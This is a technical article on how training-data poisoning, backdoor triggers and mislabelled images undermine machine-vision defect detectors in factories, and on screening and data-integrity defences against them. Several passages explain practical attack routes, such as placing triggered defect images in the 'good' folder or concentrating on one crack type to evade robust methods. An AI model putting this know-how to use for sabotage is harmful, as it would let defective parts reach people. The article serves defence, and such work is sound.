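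Other limits are harder to fix. All the welds were on one type of steel in one thickness, and the test probably used a single weld. At 778 frames a second, neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so 10,000 frames from 12 videos contain much less variety than 10,000 separate photographs would. The study also tried only one network. It shows that this kind of backdoor is possible, but another plant could not rely on the 2% as a threshold.

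### Why altered images did more here than on steel

*Poisoning Object Detection Models for Surface Defect Inspection in Steel Manufacturing* reports that altering more than half the images in one class had little effect. The wrong-label attack on the welds doesn't contradict this, because it changed labels as well as pixels. The clean-label attack is the proper comparison, and it succeeded about 95% of the time after altering half the images in one class.

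Much of this contrast may come from what each team measured. The steel team measured inspection accuracy. By that measure, the clean-label attack on the welds also had little effect, as accuracy on clean frames fell from 99.26% to 99.23%. The damage appeared only when the researchers added the patch of light to the test images. If the steel team tested on unaltered images, their results could have missed a backdoor. Adding the same alterations to the test images would reveal it.

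The type of model probably matters too. A classifier gives one answer per image, so a trigger only has to change one decision. A detector proposes many overlapping boxes, so an attack that hides a defect has to suppress every box that would have marked it. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026) found in *BadDet+* that data poisoning alone did this unreliably. When they deleted the training boxes around traffic signs that carried a trigger, the trained detectors missed between 4% and 94% of such signs, depending on the detector. In photographs of real signs with real triggers, the range was 0.5% to 70%.

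Attacks that tried to change an object's class had a different weakness. On everyday photographs, the detectors nearly always reported the attacker's class, but in 45% to 76% of cases they also reported the true class. If a detector inspecting steel marked the same spot as both "harmless scale" and "crack", the plant would still reject the part as long as it acts on the more serious label.

Dunnett and colleagues got much more consistent results from an attack that also changes the training procedure. It made the detector miss 93% to 98% of the signs in digital tests and 60% to 85% with real triggers. The attack requires control over training, which an outside firm that trains the factory's detector would have but someone who can only edit images would not.

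## Detectors trained on good parts when some of the parts are defective

In the screen-printing data, correctly labelled defects far outnumbered the overlooked ones. An anomaly detector lacks this protection because none of its training examples are labelled as defects.

### How a memory bank works

PatchCore is a widely used memory-bank detector. A network pretrained on everyday photographs converts each training image into a grid of features, each a list of numbers that describes one small patch of the image. PatchCore pools the features from all the training images and keeps a subset, often 10%, as its memory bank.

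To inspect a new part, PatchCore computes the part's patch features in the same way and finds the nearest stored feature for each. In the notation of Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *SoftPatch+*, the distance is:

patch score = min ‖p − m‖, over all m in M

Here p is the new patch's feature, M is the memory bank, and ‖p − m‖ is the straight-line distance from p to a feature m in the bank. An image's score is essentially its highest patch score, because a defect may cover only one patch.

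Suppose each feature has two numbers (real ones have hundreds) and good metal gives features close to (1, 1). The plant rejects any part with a feature more than 1 away from the nearest stored feature. A new part has a scratch with the feature (4.2, 4.8). Its distance from (1, 1) is √(3.2² + 3.8²) ≈ 5.0, so the plant rejects the part. Now suppose one of the training images showed a scratch with the feature (4, 5). The nearest stored feature is then only √(0.2² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.28 away, and the part passes.

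The detector still catches other defects. A dent at (−3, 2) is 4.1 from the nearest stored feature, and a much deeper scratch at (5, 6.5) is 1.8 away, so both parts fail as before. Because of the bad image, the detector misses only scratches that resemble the one in it, and a general test could easily fail to reveal the problem.

PatchCore uses only the distance to the nearest feature in its memory bank, so one bad feature is enough to make a similar defect look normal, even if the bank also holds thousands of good features.

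The way PatchCore chooses its subset makes this worse. It repeatedly adds the feature that is farthest from those it has already kept, so that the bank covers everything in the training data. A scratch is far from everything else, so PatchCore is very likely to keep it, whereas a random 10% sample would usually leave it out. (The design does have one advantage after a mistake, which is that a plant can delete an image's features from the bank without retraining a network.)

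### Replacing good images with defective ones

In *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (2025), Baitieva, Bouaouni and colleagues from the car-parts supplier Valeo and the chipmaker Intel replaced 4%, 8% and 16% of the good training images with the same number of defective ones. They did this for 15 kinds of product, including pills and electrical connectors, and averaged the results over three random selections.

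The two main scores were image AUROC and AUPRO. Image AUROC is the probability that the detector rates a random defective image as more abnormal than a random good one, so random guessing would give 50%. AUPRO, the localisation score, measures how much of each defective area the detector marks, averaged over thresholds at which it wrongly marks at most 30% of the defect-free surface.

| Training images replaced | PatchCore: image AUROC | PatchCore: localisation | Reverse Distillation: image AUROC | Reverse Distillation: localisation |
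|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 89.2 | 91.4 | 87.5 | 92.9 |
| 4% | 87.3 | 81.9 | 85.4 | 91.5 |
| 8% | 86.3 | 81.1 | 85.0 | 92.0 |
| 16% | 84.7 | 79.7 | 84.0 | 92.0 |

At 16% contamination, PatchCore had lost 4.5 points of image AUROC and 11.7 points of localisation. Reverse Distillation, which works differently, had lost 3.5 and 0.9. (Its loss of image AUROC may be even smaller, because the paper's results for the separate datasets imply a clean score of 86.6, not 87.5.)

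The researchers also measured what share of good parts each detector could pass at an escape rate of 2%. This share fell from 37.0% to 26.8% for PatchCore and from 33.1% to 30.6% for Reverse Distillation. A plant that used PatchCore to reduce its inspectors' workload would have to send them 73% of its good parts instead of 63%.

PatchCore's large loss of localisation comes almost entirely from VIADUCT, which here covers 12 products with fewer than 230 images each on average. PatchCore's localisation score on that dataset fell by 20.5 points, from 90.2 to 69.7, and most of the drop had already happened at 4% contamination. On the pills, the score fell by only 3.0 points.

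Perhaps a few defective images cause most of the damage, since a second example of a defect adds little once the bank holds the first. But the clean and contaminated runs may also have differed in some other way. Replacing 4% of the images with defective ones raised the image AUROC of InReaCh, a method designed for contaminated data, by 7 points. It also raised the share of defects that PatchCore caught at a 2% false reject rate from 56.9% to 87.1%. It is hard to see why defective training images would help so much, and Baitieva and colleagues say this effect needs further investigation.

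The comparison between 4% and 16% is safer. Over that range, PatchCore lost 2.6 points of image AUROC and 2.2 points of localisation, while Reverse Distillation lost 1.4 points of image AUROC and gained 0.5 points of localisation. Reverse Distillation still does better, but by a much smaller margin than in the full table.

### How much contamination is realistic?

Baitieva and colleagues expect contamination because human inspectors can miss up to 25% of certain types of defect, a figure they cite from a 1983 study. But that miss rate wouldn't usually produce 16% contamination. If inspectors miss a quarter of all defects, about 14% of parts must be defective before inspection for the "good" folder to reach 4% contamination, and about 43% for it to reach 16%. On a line where 1% of parts are defective, contamination would be about 0.25%.

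Other experiments use training sets in which as many as 40% of the parts are defective. Wang and colleagues justify this by saying that up to 38.5% of products may be defective in some applications, but they cite a survey of wrong labels in machine learning, not of factories.

Even a low rate of contamination can matter, because the parts that inspectors miss probably show the same few hard-to-see defects, and a memory bank needs only one example of each to treat similar defects as normal. Contamination also occurs in published data. Wang and colleagues found many small scratches among the "good" training images of one of the three products in BTAD, a public set of images from industrial cameras.

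### Why Reverse Distillation lost less

Reverse Distillation doesn't store examples. It uses a fixed, pretrained network (the teacher) to turn an image into features, and trains a second network (the student) to rebuild those features from a compressed version. After training on good parts, the student can rebuild normal surface well and unfamiliar defects badly. At each position, the anomaly score is:

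1 − cos(t, s), summed over three layers of the network

The teacher's features are t and the student's are s. The score is zero when t and s point in the same direction, and it rises as the angle between them grows.

*Isolating to Harness* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why a few defective images do this design little harm. First, most of the surface the student trains on is normal. *Leveraging Learning Bias for Noisy Anomaly Detection* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a defect typically covers less than 1% of an image, so even if 16% of the images are defective, defects make up less than 0.16% of the area on which the student trains. Second, defects vary, so a student that has learned to rebuild one crack may still rebuild the next one badly.

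In PatchCore, a rare feature counts as much as a common one. Even if a scratch makes up only 0.16% of the training data, any similar scratch is at a distance of almost zero from it.

This advantage doesn't appear on every dataset. In the results that Zhang and colleagues compare for Real-IAD, a benchmark with 30 kinds of object, PatchCore's image AUROC fell from 91.3% to 88.1% at 40% contamination, while Reverse Distillation's fell further, from 89.3% to 84.5%. Neither method's localisation score fell by as much as half a point.

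### When the same defect comes back

A detector's accuracy seems to depend more on whether the defects that contaminated its training appear again during inspection than on which design a plant chooses. Wang and colleagues tested this on MVTec AD, a standard benchmark of 15 objects and textures. They added defective images from the test set to the training set, at 10% contamination. When they removed these images from the test set, PatchCore reached an image AUROC of 98.4%, close to the 98.9% it reached with clean training data. Its AUROC fell to 77.8% when they left the images in the test set and trained on slightly rotated, shifted or noisy copies.

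At 40% contamination with recurring defects, PatchCore scored about 24%, far below chance. It rated most of the defective images as more normal than good ones because each defect had a near-copy in the memory bank and a new good part did not.

Reverse Distillation did no better. In the same pair of tests at 10% contamination, Liu and colleagues measured an image AUROC of 97.2% without recurring defects and 70.8% with them. The localisation score hardly changed, at 91.6 and 90.1. The defects probably still stood out a little from the surface around them, but not enough to lift the image's score above those of good parts. The stable localisation that Baitieva and colleagues found therefore doesn't guarantee that the detector will reject a defective part. They also don't say whether the defective images they used for training stayed in the test set.

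Wang and colleagues argue that the test with recurring defects is closer to real production, where defects often look alike. A worn die, for example, can leave the same scratch in the same place on thousands of parts. But two such scratches would differ more than an image and its rotated copy, so PatchCore's result in most plants would probably be between 77.8% and 98.4%.

Contamination can also cause escapes by raising the threshold, an effect that AUROC doesn't measure. Suppose a plant sets its threshold so that the detector rejects 1% of a separate set of 200 "good" images. If eight of those images (4%) show defects and get the eight highest scores, the threshold ends up between the second and third highest scores, and six of the eight defects fall below it. About three quarters of similar defects on the line will then pass, even if the detector ranks every defective part above every good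 one.

### Pruning the memory bank

SoftPatch+ tries to remove defective patches before they enter the memory bank. It compares the patches at the same position in all the training images and gives each an outlier score. One measure, the local outlier factor, divides the density of features around a patch's neighbours by the density around the patch itself, so it is about 1 for an ordinary patch and higher for an isolated one. The second measure is a patch's distance from the centre of a bell-shaped distribution fitted to the features at its position. SoftPatch+ ranks the patches by each measure and averages the two ranks.

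It then discards the 15% of patches with the highest scores, or 50% for a separate bank that it uses to locate defects. Because it discards patches instead of whole images, the sound surface around a scratch stays in the training data. At 40% contamination with recurring defects, an earlier version called SoftPatch reached an image AUROC of 89.6% when it removed patches, but only 44.8% when it removed whole images.

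Some defective patches will survive the pruning, so each stored patch also has a weight w, based on its outlier score:

patch score = w × ‖p − m*‖

where m* is the nearest stored feature. If the scratch at (4, 5) survived with a weight of 4, the new scratch would score 4 × 0.28 ≈ 1.1, and the plant would reject the part after all.

With 10% contamination and recurring defects, SoftPatch+ reached an image AUROC of 97.6%, compared with 77.8% for PatchCore. At 40% contamination, it still reached about 95%. When the defects did not recur, SoftPatch+ scored 98.2% and PatchCore 98.4%, so SoftPatch+'s pruning did not help identify defective parts, although it did improve localisation.

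The method works best on isolated defects and on parts that always lie in the same position. Wang and colleagues set the local outlier factor to compare each patch with its six nearest neighbours, so a larger group of nearly identical scratches from a worn die could look like an ordinary cluster. The bell-shaped distribution works poorly for parts that lie at different angles. On images of screws, a version of SoftPatch that used only this distribution scored 47.5%, no better than guessing.

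### The three stages of MeDS

*Memory-Distilled Selection for Noise-Robust Anomaly Detection* (Safarov, Park and colleagues, ICML 2026) presents MeDS, a method that uses memory banks only as a first step. It builds 100 banks, each from a random 10% of the patch features, and averages a patch's distances to all 100.

Random sampling gives rare features high scores. The scratch at (4, 5) is 5 from good metal at (1, 1). On average, ten of the 100 banks contain the scratch and give a distance of 0, while the other 90 give 5, so its average score is 4.5. A patch of good metal has so many close neighbours that almost every bank contains one, and its average stays low. But if 20 training images each have a nearly identical one-patch scratch, only about 12% of the banks contain none of them, and the average falls to about 0.6. Random banks therefore share PatchCore's weakness to repeated defects,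 though it takes many more copies to make them fail.

In the second stage, MeDS trains a student network, similar to the one in Reverse Distillation, so that its errors in rebuilding features match the average distances from the first stage. Neural networks tend to learn common patterns before rare ones, so the student's errors shrink sooner on normal surface than on defects. This widens the gap between the errors on each.

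The third stage continues the training on images that appear to be good. MeDS scores each image by its worst patch and keeps those below a threshold:

threshold = median + k × MAD

MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the typical distance of a score from the median. At first k is 0, so MeDS trains on the half of the images with the lowest scores. As k rises to 1 during training, MeDS admits more images. If the median is 2.0 and the MAD is 0.5, the threshold rises from 2.0 to 2.5.

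Safarov and colleagues applied MeDS to Dinomaly, a recent detector that also works by rebuilding features. On MVTec AD at 40% contamination, MeDS raised image AUROC from 87.38% to 99.16%. The test was demanding because the defective training images also appeared in the test set. The random banks alone reached 92.2%, and the second stage raised the score to 98.8%. The third stage added little to image AUROC but helped the detector locate defects much more precisely. On Real-IAD at the same contamination, the gain was smaller, from 87.8% to 91.0%.

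### Why most of the images must be good

If 400 of the 1,000 images in a training set are defective and MeDS ranks the images accurately, the 500 with the lowest scores can all be good. If 600 are defective, only 400 are good, so the lowest-scoring 500 must include at least 100 defective images, however accurate the ranking is. MeDS would then train on those defects as examples of normal surface.

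A method that uses no labels can only treat what is common as good. If most brackets in the training set had the same scratch, an unscratched bracket would be the outlier.

The median threshold requires a majority of good images, but it also depends on the first two stages having worked. With 400 defective images, a poor ranking could still put most of them in the lower half.

### Ranking images for human review

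A plant can also use MeDS scores to decide which training images a person should check first. Safarov and colleagues sorted the images from most to least abnormal and counted how many a reviewer would have to check to find every defective one. On MVTec AD, at 10%, 20% and 40% contamination, the reviewer would have to check substantially fewer images with MeDS scores than with Dinomaly's own scores.

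Even with a perfect ranking, a reviewer must look at 400 images to find 400 defects, which limits the saving. The saving is also harder to achieve in practice because plant staff, unlike the researchers, don't know how many defects there are. After 50 good images in a row, a reviewer can't tell whether another defect lies further down the list. Even so, a person can recognise an unusual but good part and keep it in the training set, which an automatic filter can't do.

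### Good parts that look unusual

Suppose 30 of a plant's 1,000 training images show brackets from a second supplier, with a slightly darker finish. All 30 parts are good, but a filter may give them high anomaly scores because there are so few of them. If it removes them, the detector never learns that the dark finish is normal and may reject every dark bracket. A line that makes 2,000 parts a day in the same proportions would then have 60 false rejects daily. These errors would lower image AUROC by at most about 3 percentage points, so the filter could look harmless on a benchmark.

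Safarov and colleagues acknowledge that MeDS may discard some informative good images. On clean data, it lowered Dinomaly's image AUROC slightly, from 99.64% to 99.37% on MVTec AD and from 98.47% to 97.53% on VisA, another industrial benchmark. In the same tests, FUN-AD, a method that assumes some training images are defective, scored 97.7% on MVTec AD at 40% contamination but only 81.9% when every image was good.

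The filter by Zhang and colleagues is especially drastic because it discards 60% of the training images even when none of them are defective. It splits the training set into five parts, trains a detector on each, averages their scores, and keeps only the images that look most normal. At 40% contamination on Real-IAD, it reached an image AUROC of 87.0%, lower than the 88.1% of PatchCore without any filter. It used Dinomaly as its detector, and Safarov and colleagues measured 87.8% for Dinomaly alone, so the filter may not have helped at all at that contamination level.

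Liu and colleagues keep all the training images, split them into two or three subsets, and train a separate student on each. A student that has never seen a particular scratch tends to rebuild it as normal surface. A final student learns from these outputs to do the same, so its output differs greatly from the teacher's features where there is a scratch. At 10% contamination with recurring defects, this raised Reverse Distillation from 70.8% to 97.1%. Training took about five times as long (45 minutes instead of 9 for one product), but inspection needs only the final student. The method can become less effective if near-identical defects end up in several subsets, since each student may then have learned to rebuild them.

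In *Multi-Cue Anomaly Detection and Localization under Data Contamination*, Das and Bhuyan (2026) give suspicious images less weight in training instead of deleting them. A good but unusually dark bracket would then still influence the detector, though less than it should. They also add a few labelled images of real defects, which give the detector some evidence other than rarity of what counts as a defect.

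### Deliberate poisoning

The contamination experiments provide little evidence about sabotage, because nobody chose the defective images to get past the defence. Researchers usually picked them at random, and Safarov and colleagues deliberately spread them across defect types. A saboteur who wanted one kind of crack to pass would concentrate on that crack, and these methods handle repeated, similar defects worst. The overall contamination could be well below 10%, and the detector's average score over all defect types might barely change. The 99.16% that MeDS reached at 40% contamination therefore doesn't show that it could withstand a much smaller number of carefully chosen images.

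In *BadSAD*, Cheng, Xu and Yuan (2024) planted a backdoor in DeepSAD, an anomaly detector that learns to place normal images close to a central point in feature space and labelled abnormal images far from it. An image counts as abnormal if its distance from the centre exceeds a threshold. The trigger was a set of white squares in the corners of the image. The attackers added it only to normal training images, so every label remained correct.

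With the trigger, 87% to 97% of abnormal images passed as normal, depending on the dataset. Lowering the threshold was not a useful defence, because the attack still worked at settings that kept detection accurate. But the images were handwritten digits, clothing and everyday photographs, with one class (the digit 3, for example) treated as normal. Trousers differ from T-shirts much more than a weld with a hairline crack differs from a sound one, so the success rates may not carry over to industrial images.

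The attackers also controlled the training and changed the loss to pull images with the trigger towards normal ones. When Cheng and colleagues added the same correctly labelled images but did not change the training procedure, the attack success rate was only 4% on digits and 19% on clothing. On photographs it was 55%, but the clean detector already passed 27% of the abnormal photographs that had the trigger.

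A simpler attack, used for comparison, is a greater concern for a factory. It puts the trigger on abnormal images and labels them "normal", without changing the training procedure. It succeeded 85% of the time on digits, 80% on clothing and 71% on photographs. On digits and clothing, the detector's accuracy without the trigger was no lower than a clean model's. The equivalent in a factory is to put images of defective parts that carry the trigger in the "good" folder, which requires only write access to that folder.

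PatchCore would probably be harder to fool with a trigger in the corner of the image. It scores each patch separately and uses the highest score, so a familiar white square in one corner doesn't lower the score of a crack in the middle. But a saboteur wouldn't need a trigger, because a picture of a crack in the training set can be enough to let similar cracks through.

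## Checking images and labels before training

A plant can search for poisoned images before it trains the model. Few plants have time to study 10,000 images closely, so the search usually starts with a screen, a program that gives every training image a suspicion score and flags those with the highest scores.

Many factories already have anomaly detectors, which are software that finds things that look out of place. In *AutoDetect*, Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) tried four such detectors, including PatchCore, as screens for poisoned images. The researchers, from the Dutch research organisation TNO, wanted to protect models that detect military vehicles.

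### How much poison the attack needed

The team first poisoned some vehicle detectors. They collected 1,456 images of civilian cars, military trucks and tanks, added a small patch to some of the training images, and relabelled the vehicles in those images as military trucks. The attack succeeded if a detector misclassified a vehicle in a patched test image as a military truck.

The table gives results for one detector, YOLOv10. Each range covers nine patch sizes. The F1-score measures how well the detector still worked on clean test images.

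| Share of all training images poisoned | Attack success rate | F1-score on clean images |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 94.9 |
| 20% | 5–10% | 88–92 |
| 30% | 17–39% | 80–86 |
| 40% | 37–50% | 65–77 |

This attack is weak compared with the one on laser welds, which worked with 2% of all frames. It's probably even weaker than it looks in the table. In many cases the detectors made the same mistake just as often on clean images, so the wrong labels may have taught them to report too many trucks rather than to respond to the patch. Liezenga and colleagues point out that somebody could notice this much mislabelling by looking through the data or testing the model on correctly labelled images. An earlier version of the attack reached 75.7% on everyday photographs with 30% of the images poisoned.

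### Factory anomaly detectors as screens

For the screening test, the researchers patched a copy of every test image in their own collection and in two public collections of everyday photographs, MS COCO and VOC2007. The AUROC figures here measure how well the screening separates patched images from clean ones.

| Screen | MS COCO | VOC2007 | Military vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDetect | 96.5% | 97.0% | 94.1% |
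| TRACE | 92.4% | 93.9% | not tested |
| PAD | 63.3% | 72.5% | 90.2% |
| PaDiM | 63.7% | 55.5% | 53.8% |
| PatchCore, CFA, EfficientAD | about 50% | not tested | not tested |

PAD and TRACE are specialised patch detectors. TRACE needs access to the trained model, and its figures come from its own developers. The last two rows show the anomaly detectors from industrial inspection, and three of the four did no better than guessing.

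The researchers suspect that PatchCore's memory bank couldn't represent such varied scenes. They also had to build it from only 5% of the MS COCO training images, because it would otherwise have needed more than 100 GB of memory. Pictures of one bracket under one lamp vary far less, so PatchCore might work much better for screening images in a factory. But the plant would have to build the bank from images checked by hand, or PatchCore would treat the trigger as normal.

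### How AutoDetect scores an image

AutoDetect uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it. This one learned from everyday photographs, so it rebuilds ordinary scenes well and strange patches badly. AutoDetect measures the error at every pixel, then slides a window of 25 × 25 pixels over the image:

- slice error = average error of the pixels inside the window
- image score = the largest slice error anywhere in the image

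It flags an image if this score is high compared with the errors on clean images. Liezenga and colleagues recommend a threshold at the 95th percentile or higher.

The window keeps a small patch from being lost in the average. A 25 × 25 pixel patch covers only 0.6% of a 320 × 320 image but fills one window completely. A 10 × 10 patch fills just 16% of the window, and AUROC for patches of that size on MS COCO was 50.3%. Shrinking the window to match the patch raised AUROC only to 63.2%.

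In the researchers' own attacks with 30% of the images poisoned, the 10-pixel patch had the highest success rate of all nine sizes against YOLOv10, at 39.4%. This result doesn't support their doubt that such small patches can poison a model effectively.

The threshold also needs care. As described, AutoDetect fits a bell curve to the errors of all the slices in the clean images. A 320 × 320 image has room for 144 separate slices, so even in a clean image the largest error will nearly always be above the 95th percentile. That is inconsistent with the 95% accuracy the researchers report on VOC2007 at that threshold, so perhaps they fitted the curve only to the largest error in each image. A plant that copies the method should fit the curve that way, and can then expect to flag roughly 5% of its clean images.

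AutoDetect takes little work to set up. For the military images, the researchers needed only 99 clean images to set the threshold and did not retrain the autoencoder.

Autoencoder screening works best on patches with strong contrast, and Liezenga and colleagues don't expect it to work on attacks without a patch. It can't detect label poisoning, because the pixels haven't changed. The patch of light on the welds would probably also go undetected, since an autoencoder can easily reconstruct a smooth white area. The researchers didn't delete the flagged images and retrain a detector, so their experiment doesn't show how much of an attack would survive the screening.

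### Screening with a model trained on the suspect data

Other screening methods train a model on the suspect data and then examine its internal features. If the data includes cracked welds with a patch of light and the label "good", the model learns to classify those images by the light and images of sound welds by the look of the metal. The two groups should therefore produce different features even though they share a label.

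Activation clustering divides the features of each class into two groups and looks for signs that one of them is poisoned, such as an unusually small size. Spectral signatures finds the direction v in which the features of a class vary most, and scores each image by how far it lies from the class average along that direction:

score = ((f − μ) · v)²

Here f is the image's feature vector and μ is the average for its class. If the poisoned images form a group to one side, v tends to point towards them, which gives them high scores. SPECTRE, a later method, estimates the normal spread of the features in a way that poisoned images distort less. A plant doesn't know the poisoning rate, but *Just a little human intelligence feedback!* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2025) points out that both spectral signatures and SPECTRE need it to decide how many images to remove.

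These methods have a more specific problem in factories, where defects are rare. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RPP*, put a trigger on handwritten digits from nine rare classes and relabelled them as the one common class. The factory equivalent is to relabel defects as "good". When the common class was twice as large as each rare one, activation clustering caught 61.8% of the poisoned images. It caught 31.5% at 100 to 1 and only 0.1% at 200 to 1. Another screen, SCALE-UP, caught all of them at 100 to 1 but also flagged 84.3% of the clean images. As the imbalance grew, the same number of poisoned images also made the attack succeed more often.

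The dataset of 10,000 images with 500 defects has 19 defect-free images for each defective one. On a line where 1% of the parts are defective, unselected images would have a ratio of 99 to 1.

Lin and colleagues propose a screen that depends less on class sizes because it tests one image at a time. It adds random noise to the image several times and measures how much the model's answer moves:

RPP = the largest change in any class's probability, averaged over the noisy copies

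For example, noise might lower the probability of "good" from 90% to 70% for an ordinary image, but only from 99% to 98% for an image with a trigger. The score is the drop in probability, so the first image scores 0.20 and the second 0.01. A low score is suspicious because triggers tend to keep the model's prediction stable. The method needs some clean images to set the threshold, and it can't be expected to flag a mislabelled image without a trigger.

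### Checking labels with independent features

A model trained on wrong labels is unreliable for finding them, because it has learned to fit them. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, measured how much this matters using an attack called FLIP, which changes labels but not images. FLIP changed 1,500 of the dataset's 50,000 labels (3%), chosen so that the model learned to respond to a trigger that was not in any training image. When the researchers added the trigger to test images of one class, the model gave the label the attacker wanted for 99.7% of them.

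Their simplest check finds the 20 images most similar to a given image and counts how many have a different label:

disagreement = neighbours with a different label ÷ 20

If a crack is labelled "good" and 18 of its 20 neighbours are labelled "crack", its disagreement is 0.9. The check flags anything above 0.5.

How well this check works depends on which model's features it uses to measure similarity. In a test where the attack mainly relabelled dogs as cats, the check reached an AUROC of only 54.6% with features from the poisoned model. It reached 96.7% with features from DINOv2, a public image model trained without these labels. A model with the same architecture as the poisoned one, but trained on correct labels, gave 99.5%, so the wrong labels had made the poisoned model's features less useful for this check.

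A plant could run the same check with DINOv2 in an afternoon. But DINOv2 was not made to inspect welds, and it may place two welds close together because they have the same lighting, not because both are cracked. Since cracks are rare, most neighbours of a cracked weld would then be sound, and the check would flag correctly labelled cracks and miss cracks labelled "good". Dey and Islam's results don't cover rare defects because their ten classes were equally common. A plant can test for this problem by looking at the neighbours of a few dozen hand-checked cracks.

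Dey and Islam also compared each image with the average features of every class. When the attack made the model classify trucks as deer, this version removed the backdoor after deleting 6% of the data. SPECTRE deleted 20% of every class, and the resulting model was slightly less accurate and had a slightly higher attack success rate. On three pairs of more similar classes, including dogs and cats, about a quarter of the attack survived the class-average check. A cracked weld and a sound one are surely more alike than a truck and a deer. The class-average version was also the first to fail against an attacker who knew about it.

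Confident Learning, a common method of finding label errors, trains a model on part of the data and uses it to predict the labels of the rest. It flags an image if the model gives another class a higher probability than the labelled one, and that probability is at least the model's average for images labelled with that other class. This suits accidental errors, such as a few cracks in the "good" folder when most similar cracks are labelled correctly. If nearly all cracks of one type are labelled "good", the model learns to predict "good" for them, so the method doesn't flag them. The method is also unsuited to clean-label attacks, because the poisoned images have correct labels.

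In Dey and Islam's tests, Confident Learning was better at ranking wrong labels than their own check on two of four class pairs. But on dogs and cats, the model retrained after Confident Learning's deletions had 2.6 times the attack success rate of the model retrained after their check's deletions. The attack's success evidently depends on which wrong labels a screen misses as well as how many. A plant comparing two screens should therefore retrain a model on the data each one keeps and test both models.

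### Images that a model learns too quickly

A model usually learns a trigger faster than it learns the real differences between classes. Zhao and Wressnegger (2026), in *Anti-Backdoor Coreset Selection via Cumulative Entropy*, use this to choose a smaller training set (a coreset) that contains almost no poison. They measure the model's uncertainty about each image by its entropy:

H = −Σ p ln p

The sum runs over the classes, and p is the probability the model gives to each. A prediction of 99% "good" and 1% "defective" has an entropy of 0.06, while one of 70% and 30% has an entropy of 0.61. The model's predictions for images with a trigger have low entropy from early in training.

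The method trains a model on all the data and records the entropy of its prediction for each image after every pass. Measurements from a single pass are unreliable, so the method averages them over 40 passes. During each pass, it also makes the model less certain about images that are already hard for it to classify, which widens the gap in entropy between these and the poisoned images. It then keeps the images with the highest average entropy and trains a new model on them from scratch.

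Zhao and Wressnegger tested this method on everyday images with eight backdoor attacks, mostly with 5% of the whole dataset poisoned. The method kept about 55% of the images. At most 0.54% of the kept images were poisoned, and in four of the eight cases none were. The attack success rate fell from at least 95% to an average of 1.8%, with 5.7% in the worst case, and average accuracy barely changed (94.38% compared with 94.41%). The method also stopped the one clean-label attack among the eight. Each of the five earlier defences in the comparison failed against at least one attack.

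The same rule could do harm when applied to ordinary label errors. A crack labelled "good" contradicts similar images labelled "crack", so the model may remain uncertain about it for a long time, and the method would then keep it. The main experiments don't test this. Plant operators worried about both triggers and careless labelling would need a second check for the labels.

It's also unclear how the method would affect rare defects. If it discarded 45% of 500 defect images, 275 would remain. On the everyday images, the mix of classes stayed similar under every attack tested, but those classes started out equally large.

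### Clustering with a little human help

LABOR, a method by Luo and colleagues, trains a classifier on the labelled images and separately clusters the same images without using the labels. A person then looks at up to 20 images from each cluster and names the cluster. LABOR removes every image for which the classifier's prediction differs from the cluster's name. For example, an image of a dog with a trigger and the label "airplane" still looks like a dog, so it falls in the dog cluster, but the classifier labels it "airplane".

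Naming a cluster requires only a few images. If 80% of the images in a cluster are of the same kind, the majority of 15 randomly chosen images gives the right name 99.6% of the time.

In one test, Luo and colleagues poisoned 1% of a 50,000-image dataset, or about 500 images. LABOR removed 5,253 images. The attack success rate fell from 99.7% to 11.7%, and accuracy dropped by only 0.3 percentage points. But at least 4,750 of the removed images, or 90%, were clean. The researchers could lose that many because the dataset had ten classes of 5,000 images each.

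LABOR can't detect clean-label attacks, because the classifier's output matches the cluster. It would probably work poorly on welds too, since the clusters could reflect lighting or part type more than cracks.

### Why flags need review

In the earlier example, someone relabelled 50 of the 500 defects in a dataset of 10,000 images as "good". Suppose a screen catches 90% of the poisoned images and wrongly flags 2% of the clean ones, which would be a good result for most of the methods above.

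- poisoned images flagged: 0.90 × 50 = 45
- clean images flagged: 0.02 × 9,950 = 199
- share of flags that are right: 45 ÷ (45 + 199) ≈ 18%

More than four out of five flags are wrong because there are 199 times as many clean images as poisoned ones. If 5% of the dataset were poisoned, as in many experiments, about 70% of the screen's flags would be correct. Results published at that poisoning rate can therefore make a screen look much more precise than it would be in a factory. AutoDetect's 5% false alarm rate would give the plant about 500 wrong flags and at most 50 right ones.

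The number of flags is also weak evidence of an attack, because the screen would flag about 200 images even if none were poisoned, compared with 244 here.

The false alarms are unlikely to be spread evenly. Defects are rare and look unusual, so a screen that searches for unusual images will tend to flag them. Suppose 100 of the 199 false alarms are among the 450 correctly labelled defects. If the plant deletes every flagged image without checking it, it loses 22% of those defects. The plant could lose a larger share of the rarest type of crack, which may have only a handful of examples.

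If a person checks the flagged images instead, the plant keeps those 100 images and can correct the 45 wrong labels, leaving 495 correctly labelled defects. At 15 seconds per image, checking 244 images takes about an hour. A random selection of 244 images would contain only one or two poisoned ones, so the screen is still very useful for deciding which images to check first, as with the MeDS rankings.

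Comparing flagged images side by side can help reveal a clean-label attack, which reviewing the flags one at a time won't expose. The images may share something odd, such as the same bright patch, upload date or user account.

### Controlling who can change the data

Preventing bad changes is easier than finding them among 10,000 images. Most people who handle the images need to add new ones, but few need to edit or relabel old ones. A plant can give the camera computer permission only to add files, and open the system integrator's account only during maintenance visits. It could also require a second person to approve every label change from "defective" to "good", since that is the dangerous direction.

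*AI Data Security* (2025), a guide by the American National Security Agency, CISA (the American cybersecurity agency), the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and Britain, recommends recording changes to the data in a signed log that users can add to but not rewrite. Whoever changes the data signs the change. Before each training run, the software checks the database's certificate, and if the check fails, the plant stops training and audits the data.

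The guide also recommends cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and changing even one pixel produces a different code. But moving a picture from the "defective" folder to the "good" folder doesn't change the file or its hash, so a plant that hashes only its images would miss the simplest form of label poisoning. It should list each image's hash with its label and any bounding boxes, then hash and sign the whole list.

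Each signed list can serve as a numbered version of the dataset. If version 13 has 50 more images labelled "good" than version 12 but no new images, an engineer can compare the two lists to see which labels changed. Recording which version each model was trained on also helps trace a failure later.

Hashes can also reveal tampering in data from outside the plant. Some public datasets are lists of links to pictures on other people's websites. When a website's address expires, anyone can buy it and replace the pictures. The NSA guide says an attacker could gain enough control over one such dataset for as little as $60. If the publisher lists a hash for every picture, the plant can discard any picture that no longer matches its hash.

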